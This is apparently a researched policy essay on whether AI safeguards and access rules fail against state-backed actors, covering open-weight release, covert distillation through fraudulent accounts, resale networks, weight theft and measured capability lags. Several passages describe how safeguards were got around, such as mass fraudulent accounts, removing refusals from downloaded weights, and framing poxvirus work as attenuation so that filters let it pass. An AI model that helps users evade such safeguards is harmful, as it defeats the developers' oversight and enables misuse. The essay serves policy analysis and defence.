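# Do AI safety rules fail against determined states, and what follows for open release?

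## What is the argument, and whom is it about?

AI companies and governments restrict who may use the most capable AI models and what those models will do. Some restrictions are meant to keep hackers and people trying to make biological weapons from getting help. Others, mostly American, are meant to keep rival states, above all China, from catching up. A common objection to both is that they bind only people willing to obey them. On this view, a government that badly wants the same capability will copy it, steal it, develop its own or download a foreign equivalent, so the rules mostly burden everyone else. That objection has become central to the dispute over whether companies should publish powerful models for anyone to download.

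### Models, safeguards and access rules

A trained AI model is in practice a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The developer of a closed model keeps the file private and lets people use the model only through an app or a programming interface. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, so anyone with enough hardware can download, run and modify it. Most open-weight models are not fully open source, because developers usually withhold the training code and data, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed. A frontier model is one of the most capable models, open or closed, at a given time.

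Safeguards are measures a developer takes to stop harmful use, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and monitoring accounts and banning some of them. Access rules limit who may use a model at all, whether by contract, company policy or government order. According to OODA Loop, the US government placed export restrictions in June 2026 on Mythos and Fable, two models from the American company Anthropic, partly because of a report that users could get past the guardrails against cyberattacks. Chip export controls apply at an earlier stage, by restricting the hardware developers need for training. Just Security notes that both the Biden and Trump administrations have applied them to China.

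Safeguards and access rules both depend heavily on the developer keeping the weights private. As Zhang (2026) points out in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, the developer can then update filters, revoke access, monitor how people use the model or shut it down. Once the weights are public, the developer can do none of this, and nobody can recall the copies. Users can also train the refusals out of a model they have downloaded. Researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its weights, acknowledge this risk. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) warn that further training could compromise the safety protections of a public model.

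### Distillation and marginal risk

Distillation means training a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, which is usually stronger. Suppose a developer asks a strong model how many divisors 360 has. The model factorises 360 into 2³ × 3² × 5, multiplies 4 by 3 by 2 and answers 24. The developer saves the question and worked answer as a pair, then adjusts the weaker model's weights to make it more likely to produce that working when given the question. One pair has almost no effect, but many pairs across many kinds of problem can pass on much of the teacher's skill. DeepSeek did this openly with its own R1 model. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), it used about 800,000 samples curated with R1 to tune much smaller students, built on models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and reported that they beat its attempts to train small models directly.

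The student model's developer never needs to see the teacher model's weights, so Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, objects to calling distillation theft. Sokhansanj adds that the practice is common. For example, Elon Musk testified that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some degree. The dispute is mostly about covert distillation, in which someone violates a provider's terms by using false accounts or other deception to collect its models' outputs.

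Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. If anyone can already download a model that finds software flaws as well as the new one does, publishing the new one adds little risk. The argument about determined states is essentially a claim about marginal risk, namely that a state that already has a substitute, meaning another model good enough for the same task, gains little from a release and loses little from a ban. Bengio and colleagues caution that small increments can add up to a large total, even if each looks acceptable when a developer makes it. Each release also becomes part of the baseline for judging the next.

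### From DeepSeek R1 to the disputes of 2026

Concern about open weights predates the present debate. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that a US government review concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting them, but recommended building the capacity to monitor and act.

DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 changed the argument. The company had relied heavily on reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for correct answers to problems that a program could check. An early version's score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The finished model performed comparably to OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks, and anyone could download it. It was also developed in China, to which the United States had restricted sales of the best chips. Nvidia, the leading maker of those chips,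 lost nearly 17% of its market value in a day, or about $560 billion, The Washington Times (2025) reported.

Many people took R1 as proof that restriction does not work. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) reads it as showing that export controls and access limits cannot by themselves prevent highly capable models from emerging. But R1 is weaker evidence about rule-breaking states than it looks. Fortune (2025) reported DeepSeek's statement that it had acquired 10,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips before the controls, and that it had trained V3, the model on which it built R1, on H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the controls. On that account, DeepSeek did not evade the chip rules but worked within them. Those rules left a capable company a good deal of room, so its success is weaker evidence about what tighter rules would do.

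Most of the positions people still hold date from the same weeks. OpenAI said it was reviewing whether DeepSeek had improperly distilled its models. Howard Lutnick, President Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, promised stricter controls. In an Asia Financial article based on Reuters reporting, a person familiar with a major laboratory's thinking said only strict identity checks on customers could stop such copying. An investor in the same article thought nothing could stop it as long as good open models were available to everyone.

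The dispute intensified in 2026. In February, Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had collected its models' outputs through thousands of fraudulent accounts. The restrictions on Mythos and Fable followed in June. On 16 July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that within a day replaced Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched coding leaderboard, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). The US Treasury secretary then announced an investigation into Chinese intellectual-property theft and raised the prospect of sanctions, according to the Atlantic Council.

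### The argument in four steps

In its strongest form the argument runs as follows.

1. Rules bind those who comply with them.
2. A determined state can get a comparable capability anyway.
3. Restriction therefore falls mainly on compliant users, among them the defenders who protect systems and people from attack.
4. Policy should therefore change.

Step 1 is close to true by definition for contracts and laws, but less true of technical safeguards. A filter blocks a request whether or not the sender respects the rule behind it, and getting past it takes skill, time or a disguised request, though Bengio and colleagues find that attackers still succeed at a high rate.

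The argument depends most on step 2. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, lists the routes: independent development, theft, leakage, distillation, access through intermediaries, and foreign or competitor releases. A state needs only the first route that succeeds, so closing a single one may achieve little. But "comparable" must be defined for a particular task and date. The task matters because, as Commey notes, a model can be good enough to find software vulnerabilities without being able to carry out an intrusion on its own. The date matters because withholding a capability can still delay a state, for example by a year, even if the state eventually gets it.

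Advocates of step 3 can point to Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open models. In the summer of 2026, an AI agent system broke into its servers. Its security staff found that guardrails on American frontier models blocked their investigation because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The staff instead ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines to analyse more than 17,000 logs. Ben Thompson describes the incident in Stratechery's *Who’s Afraid of Chinese Models?* and concludes that the only viable defence is to make sure defenders have the best models too.

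Even so, step 3 does not follow from the first two steps alone, because they cover only states that can get around a rule and users who obey it. They leave out attackers who are willing to break a rule but have no other way to get the capability. If there are many such attackers, restriction may still provide most of its benefit. Commey states the sound part of the argument more narrowly: withholding a model delays only the actors who lack other routes to it, and it can delay defenders more than sophisticated adversaries if the adversaries find substitutes faster. Commey says explicitly that this does not make release the better policy, since opportunistic misuse and irreversible losses may outweigh the gain to defenders.

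Step 4 does not name a policy, and people who accept much of the first three steps have proposed different ones. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a July open letter backed by multiple companies, favours open release. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied that month by calling for tighter restrictions on chips and large-scale distillation, and for mandatory safety testing. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes giving verified people specialised knowledge that the model withholds from others. Thompson wants American law to permit the distillation of closed models, at least by American companies.

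Amodei uses step 1 to argue that banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models would do nothing to prevent misuse, since the culprits are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He disagrees with Thompson over step 2. Amodei thinks distillation can bring China within a few months of the American frontier but not level with it, and that China cannot overtake without American chips. If so, blocking routes achieves something, and the case for blocking more of them is strong. Thompson regards stopping distillation as "nearly impossible", in which case trying to stop it mainly handicaps American developers who obey the terms. An approved-user list addresses step 3 by keeping the restriction while trying to spare the people who should not bear its burden.

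### Three kinds of actor

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from asking whether a rule works without saying against whom. A state-backed adversary is a government, or a group it supports, with the money and skill to pursue a capability by several routes. An opportunistic attacker misuses a model only if access is easy. Defenders range from large corporate security teams to volunteers who maintain software in their spare time, and many have neither the budget nor the legal freedom to look for substitutes.

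A measure that fails against a state can still work against an opportunist. According to Bengio and colleagues, when a hosting website removes a dangerous model, motivated actors can still find a copy elsewhere, but the removal is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. Similarly, a skilled team can strip out the refusals built into an open-weight model, but many other users will lack the skill or incentive to do so. A measure can also work against opportunists but hinder defenders so much that it does more harm than good, as the staff at Hugging Face might well say.

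Companies have often written their safety policies with weaker attackers in mind. Zhang collected the descriptions of attackers in the policies of twelve frontier developers. For chemical and biological weapons, Amazon's policy refers to "a non-subject matter expert" and OpenAI's to "novice" actors with a basic technical background. Google DeepMind's mentions well-resourced state actors, but in connection with cyberattacks, and the policies of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia describe no particular attacker in either field. The complaint that safeguards will not stop a major power is therefore often correct but often irrelevant, because the companies were worried about other attackers.

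"Determined state" also covers a wide range. Zhang reports that researchers at RAND, an American think tank, divide the people who might steal model weights into five tiers, from amateurs, through a lone professional with a few weeks and up to $10,000, to top-priority operations by the most capable cyber institutions. The argument is most convincing at the top of that scale and doubtful lower down, even for governments. In February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" to develop weapons of mass destruction. If a closed model might give such a program real help, controlling access to it might matter.

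### Chinese companies and the Chinese state

The debate often treats Chinese companies and the Chinese government as one actor. Amodei describes large-scale distillation by Chinese companies as operations "backed by an authoritarian state". The CNAS (2026) account, from an American security think tank, similarly moves from what Chinese developers distill to what China's national security apparatus stands to gain. There are reasons to connect the two, since the government can download whatever a company publishes and has considerable power over Chinese firms. But DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba are businesses that want customers, and evidence that a business copied a model does not show that the state ordered the copying or depends on it. The difference also matters for enforcement, because a company with foreign customers has much more to lose from sanctions or a lawsuit than an intelligence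 service does.

Webster (2026) judges in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance encouraging open source with security and controllability. President Xi Jinping called for both in a speech the day after Kimi K3 appeared. China's planning ministry has tied open-source sharing to compliance systems, and its standards body is drafting rules for the release and reuse of open models, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*.

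If Beijing restricted its companies' releases, one of the routes in step 2 would narrow, but mainly for people outside China. Foreign defenders and opportunistic attackers would lose a source of new models, while the Chinese government would presumably keep its access to the companies that make them. Amodei raises the extreme case of a model that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security ministry. Neither a rule about publishing weights nor a decision to publish American ones would affect such a model.

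## How do state-backed actors get around access rules?

Step 2 of the argument, that a determined state will get a comparable capability anyway, is an empirical claim, and the evidence for it varies greatly by route. Companies have published detailed counts for covert distillation, but very little is public about the theft of weights. Nearly all the detailed evidence concerns Chinese companies, so it bears on the Chinese state only as far as the two are connected.

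### Covert distillation: the reports of February 2026

Most of the debate relies on Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), in which the company accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic does not sell Claude commercially in China, and its terms forbid using the outputs to train competing systems without permission.

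Anthropic attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek, less than 1% of the total. All three companies targeted Claude's strongest abilities, such as coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, and such grades can serve as the reward signal in reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

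Anthropic says it attributed each campaign with high confidence. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's traffic with the company's published product plans. In some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. But the report contains no account records, so outsiders cannot check the matching.

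OpenAI made a similar complaint that month in a letter to the House Select Committee on China, quoted in Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. The company said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs of American models and had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. Google reported a single campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against its Gemini models but did not say who was behind it.

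CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. CNAS compares this with the 6.4 billion tokens that the research group Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1 on worked examples, and says that even a third of the total would be larger "by orders of magnitude". That overstates the difference, since a third would be roughly 8 to 21 times as large. The companies' shares were also unequal. If DeepSeek's exchanges were of average length, they contained between 1.4 and 3.6 billion tokens, less than the 6.4 billion used for R1. The February figures are therefore much stronger evidence of large-scale copying by MiniMax than by DeepSeek, the company that started the argument. All the figures are minimums, because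 they cover only what Anthropic detected.

### Alibaba and the later allegations

In June Anthropic wrote to several senators and White House officials about operators linked to Alibaba's AI laboratory, Qwen. It said that from April to June these operators had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 28.8 million exchanges with Claude, which it called the largest such effort it had seen. Eastland reported in Bloomberg's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model* that Alibaba had no comment.

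Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes over 151 million exchanges with Claude to Alibaba between May and July, far more than the earlier figure. That period overlaps with the earlier one, so either the traffic grew very fast or Anthropic had at first identified only part of it. The September report covers seven Chinese developers, and the table gives the number of exchanges Anthropic attributes to each.

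| Company | February report | September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not named | over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count; accused of running a resale service through a shell company |
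| SenseTime | not named | no count; accused of buying transcripts of other people's exchanges |

The September counts total about 190 million exchanges, nearly twelve times the February total. The periods differ, so this is not a growth rate, but it gives little reason to think exposure and account bans had discouraged anyone.

Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and kept the answers for training. It says that in one ten-day period Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests from people who thought they were using Moonshot's own model, Kimi.

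One episode in the same report counts against the argument that restriction is futile. Zhipu tried to distill the cybersecurity abilities of Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, but gave up when Fable's safeguards degraded the results. It turned to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because its staff judged their safeguards weaker. Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts on Mythos, which the general public cannot use. This is Anthropic's favourable account of its own protections, and Zhipu still found something to copy. But the models it copied were not its first choice, which matters for step 2.

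The US government has since backed the general charge. On 8 September the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, issued a joint advisory with the FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun. According to MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*, they said these companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models, including Google's and xAI's, since at least late 2024.

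### The replies, and the case of Kimi K3

The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that none of the six companies answered requests for comment on the advisory, and that a Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. China's Commerce Ministry said that accusations of industrial-scale distillation had "no factual or legal basis" and threatened countermeasures.

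The sharpest dispute is over Kimi K3, the open-weight model that Moonshot released in July. Michael Kratsios, a senior technology official in the Trump administration, said the United States had intelligence that Moonshot had relied on Fable to build it. The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* reports that Beijing rejected this and that Moonshot had not issued a statement. In September Moonshot declined to comment on Anthropic's new report. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that researchers pointed to the lack of evidence for the distillation claim and that some stressed the model's technical innovations.

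Anthropic's September report says Moonshot collected Claude's outputs from May to July, including the last weeks before K3 appeared. But in the episode it describes in most detail, the great majority of requests went to Opus rather than Fable, and its account of Moonshot does not mention K3. There is thus considerable evidence that Moonshot trained on Claude's outputs, but the narrower charge that K3 owes its abilities to Fable rests on intelligence the government has not published.

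### How far to trust the accusers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all compete with the companies they accuse. Anthropic also uses its findings to argue for chip export controls, saying that copying at this scale takes advanced chips. In September it was preparing to go public, and NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*, a Bloomberg story, notes that cheaper models built on Anthropic's outputs could undercut it. Fortune (2026) reports the accusations alongside the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay authors in 2025, after they accused it of downloading books in bulk from pirate libraries. The settlement affects how much sympathy Anthropic deserves, but not whether its counts are accurate.

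There is still reason to believe the core of the story. A company about to sell shares gains little by revealing that its access controls failed on this scale. Three rivals reported the same practice, and three government agencies backed the claim, though the agencies may have relied partly on the companies' own data. The exact numbers are less certain, because Anthropic decides which traffic counts as distillation and resellers mix requests from many customers. Some of the accounts Anthropic attributes to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

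The best evidence from outside this circle is a Reuters review from November 2026. It covered more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. The Straits Times carried the results in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with another OpenAI model, and using the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to train Alibaba's Qwen further. Alibaba's own researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese.

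These admissions come from the people who did the work, so a competitor's motives can't explain them. But they describe milder conduct than Anthropic alleges. The researchers named the American model they used, and the published examples involve thousands of answers, not millions. The review shows that Chinese developers commonly train on American outputs, but it does not confirm the alleged use of fraudulent accounts.

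According to an American official, Chinese officials did not deny the use of distillation when the Americans raised it at meetings in Chengdu in July. They called it a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. This account is at least consistent with the Commerce Ministry's public statements, which dispute the accusation of wrongdoing more than the use of the technique.

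### Access through intermediaries

A government that can use Claude directly does not need to train a model on its outputs. A large resale market makes direct use possible in countries where American companies do not offer their services. In February, Anthropic described one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The size of the market is a poor measure of state activity, because its customers include professors, students, software developers and hobbyists, according to Lawfare, an American publication on law and security.

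Anthropic's September report has better evidence on states themselves. It describes an espionage group, which it links to the Russian state, that used Claude at every stage of its operations. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and took mail records from at least eight. Anthropic says it shut this activity down, but only after the damage was done. This is the closest match to a "state-backed adversary" in the public record, and the access rules did not keep the group out.

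The evidence on biology is more mixed. Anthropic found roughly 35 research efforts in 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could also have had military uses. In a separate case, a researcher in a country where Anthropic does not offer Claude used it for several weeks in work on a dangerous bird flu virus. Filters on the stronger models blocked such work, so the researcher used some of the weakest, and Anthropic judged the help to be mainly clerical. In another case, a reseller's customer used the much stronger Opus 5 to draft a whole grant application for poxvirus research at a state-associated laboratory in about an hour. The filters allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus.

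In these cases, access rules failed to keep people out, but safeguards still limited what some of them got. Anthropic reports that none of its misuse cases involved Mythos and only one, a distillation case, involved Fable. A state that gets an account therefore does not necessarily get the capability that people were worried about.

### Theft of weights

A state that stole a model's weights would have the model itself, without needing the research team or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars it took to train. Distillation can let a developer skip or speed up parts of its own work, but it cannot reproduce a whole model. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explained this difference to senators in April. She said the weights file is probably several terabytes, which makes it hard but not impossible to steal unnoticed (Toner,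 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*).

None of the three thefts that Toner lists involved the weights of a frontier model. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how it develops its technology. In January 2026 a court convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who had worked at Google, of stealing confidential material, much of it about Google's AI chips. In April hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American laboratories. Toner does not attribute the OpenAI or Mercor breach to any government.

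This is weak reassurance, since a successful spy service would have no reason to announce itself. Toner relied on a 2024 RAND analysis to judge whether a laboratory could hold off a top state attacker. It found that companies could improve their security immediately in many areas, but would need large long-term investment to resist more sophisticated attacks. Companies have spent heavily on security since then, but Toner did not suggest that any of them could now withstand such an attack. The most likely reading is that a major power could steal a frontier model if it made this a priority, and that nobody outside the intelligence services knows whether one has.

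### Independent development and released models

Access rules can do least about independent development. Toner told the senators that Chinese scientists and engineers are "genuinely innovative" and that it would be a mistake to make policy as if their progress rested on theft alone. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters much the same, listing advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design alongside distillation. Nobody outside the companies can directly measure how much each contributes, so the next section takes up that question.

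The word "independent" also needs care, since many of the chips are American. In February a senior US official said DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips, the fastest that Nvidia makes. In July American officials accused Moonshot too of getting Nvidia hardware despite the export controls. Neither accusation came with published evidence. Just Security reports that Chinese laboratories have also used computing power in third countries, including data centres in Southeast Asia to which they physically carried their training data.

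The last route is to use models that others have released. In July the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of AI systems, were all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). CNAS points out that developers within China can freely distill one another's models, so an ability that one company copies from an American model can spread to the rest.

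Downloading an open model is probably the easiest route for most governments outside the United States and China, though evidence of its use is scarce because developers cannot see how downloaded copies are used. One piece of evidence comes from Anthropic, which says that an IT operator working with data from an agency tied to Russia's Ministry of Defence was using DeepSeek's online service. Anthropic could see this only because DeepSeek had forwarded the requests to Claude.

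### Ties to the Chinese state and military

CSET analysed more than 9,000 requests for proposals that China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) issued in 2023 and 2024. According to IAPS's policy memo *AI Distillation Attacks*, the analysis shows that the PLA is actively seeking to use AI, including DeepSeek's models, in its operations. CSET also studied 2,857 AI-related defence contract awards from the same two years, and its article *The big threat left out of Xi's parade* (2025) describes a growing reliance on smaller dual-use companies.

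These documents are good evidence of demand. But they end in December 2024, before R1 appeared and before almost all the distillation that Anthropic has reported, so they cannot show that the army has benefited from anything copied from an American model.

Later evidence is more direct but more scattered. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, has documented dozens of PLA procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. CNAS reports that Unit 61716, which conducts psychological warfare against Taiwan, has worked with a Chinese firm on a system that runs on DeepSeek. Anthropic believes one of the Kimi users whose requests reached Claude was probably affiliated with the PLA. That user had uploaded footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and asked whether a particular person was behaving abnormally.

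All of this shows the military as a customer, but American officials go further and say that DeepSeek has willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations. According to Just Security, some members of Congress asked the Pentagon in December 2025 to designate DeepSeek as a Chinese military company.

It is even less clear whether Beijing is behind the copying. The three American agencies judged that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", which falls well short of saying the government directed them. Reuters found that government documents encourage distillation, mostly to spread cheap AI through manufacturing, but do not instruct companies to distill American models. Companies acting on government orders would have little need to ask their regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection of outputs begins, but Chinese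 developers have recently done so, according to one person familiar with the discussions.

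## How much do the restrictions slow them down?

A rule that a state or company evades may still slow it down, but nobody can observe how fast it would have moved without the rule. Evaluators can measure the lag between the release of a closed model and the release of the first open-weight model that performs as well. Chinese companies make nearly all the best open-weight models, so people often use the same figure for the gap between China and the United States.

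### The lag on cyber tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published its first estimate of the gap between open-weight and closed models in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

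AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks in areas such as exploiting software flaws, reverse engineering and cryptography. The easiest tasks suit a data analyst with no security background, and the eight hardest usually call for ten or more years' experience. AISI then looked for closed models with a similar success rate and counted the months between release dates. GLM-5.2, which Zhipu (Z.ai) released in June, did about as well as Opus 4.6 from February. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

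The upper end of the range comes from The Last Ones, a longer test in which a model must carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not led on cyber tasks even when it came out, so DeepSeek's lag on this test was longer than the headline range.

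These networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI treats them as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. The timing of the estimate is a bigger limitation. Both open models matched closed ones released by February 2026, but in April Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had recorded. The July estimate could not show whether open models would make similar gains.

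Early tests of Kimi K3 suggested that Chinese models would not catch up with the best American ones, or not soon. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3 within a week of its release. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached, on average, step 17 of The Last Ones, a simulated cyberattack. That put it ahead of GLM-5.2 at step 11 but far behind the best American models at 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it six and seven times.

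The institutes also used ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. K3 scored 32%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The best American models achieved it on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

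This assessment was preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted K3 limited the institutes to a few tests, and K3's overall cyber score is based on ExploitBench alone. The institutes also tested versions of the American models with the outer safeguards switched off, so the comparison reflects more capability than an ordinary customer can get from those models.

Within weeks, in August, Zhipu released GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported for Anthropic that it could build complete working attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview had done in April. Anthropic had an interest in this finding, because it sells a competing closed model and had restricted Mythos Preview on the grounds that others would catch up. But CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. It still trailed the best closed models by six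 to seven months, according to an Epoch AI index that Barry used in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

The frontier does not advance at a steady speed, and the same lag in months means a wider capability gap when progress is faster. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, rated 291 hacking tasks by how long they take human experts and tracked the length of task that models complete half the time. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, that length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and open models trailed closed ones by 5.7 months, so they could handle tasks about half as long. IAPS cites a British government estimate that frontier capabilities now double every four months and puts the best Chinese open models about eight months behind. That would be two doublings, so they would handle tasks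 only a quarter as long.

### The lag on general ability

Outside cybersecurity, the answer depends heavily on the choice of tests. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 in April and put it about eight months behind the American frontier, but the model looked about two months behind on DeepSeek's own published results.

CAISI's method, item response theory, comes from the analysis of school exams. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If ability equals difficulty, the probability is one half. CAISI fitted these values to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then compared abilities across release dates. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, on a scale where every 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5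 would therefore succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving.

DeepSeek V4 scored 97% on a public mathematics test where GPT-5.5 scored 100%, but only 44% against 78% on a programming benchmark that CAISI had built and kept private. A developer may have trained on public questions, deliberately or not, and can choose which results to publish, whereas CAISI had fixed its list of tests in advance. Similarly, Zhipu placed the coding of GLM-5.2, the next leading Chinese model, between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on the private programming test.

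The newest general estimates of the lag are shorter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the date each open model's weights were released with the date of the first publicly available closed model that had the same score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

| Source | Open-weight model | What the tests cover | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | DeepSeek-R1 | general ability | 130 days |
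| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 | five fields | about 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | four fields | about 6 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3 | general ability | 95 days |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | general ability | 64 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo | general ability | 175 days |

The American lead in AI seems to have narrowed by a few months, less than is often claimed. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports testimony by Chris Meserole that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months and that distillation has helped cut the lead to 4 to 6. Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, which six large American AI companies fund. His current figure is about right, but the earlier one is hard to reconcile with other measurements. Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, cited an Epoch AI estimate to Congress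 that Chinese models had been seven months behind on average since 2023. On Raschka's chart, which begins in May 2024, the major open models are mostly two to six months behind at launch. The lead may have exceeded a year for some abilities or for a short time.

On Raschka's list, Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was nearly three times as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro when it appeared in December. No export rule keeps chips from Amazon, so part of the lag must come from what companies choose to spend and publish rather than from restrictions. A short lag does not prove that restrictions failed either, since the Chinese companies might have caught up without them. Raschka also counts from the public release of closed models, so the figures leave out the months when a laboratory keeps a better model to itself or gives it only to chosen partners.

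### From a score to a working capability

The time a state needs to obtain a substitute and the time it needs to put one to work are also separate measures. On Raschka's index, K3 was 95 days behind. Moonshot offered it as a service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, so a foreign government that wanted its own copy had to wait less than two more weeks. The Chinese authorities may not have had to wait at all, and a state that already had a fraudulent Claude account could use a stronger model than K3 from the start.

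Running the copy is harder. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at one byte per parameter the weights alone fill 2.8 terabytes of memory. The recommended minimum is 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that do the calculations. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) gives a rental price of $7.19 an hour for Nvidia's B300 chip. At that price, 64 of them would cost about $460 an hour, or $4 million for a year of continuous use. An intelligence service could easily afford that, but a volunteer who maintains software could not. Most people will therefore rent access to K3 from a company that hosts it, and that company can monitor them much as the developer of a closed model would.

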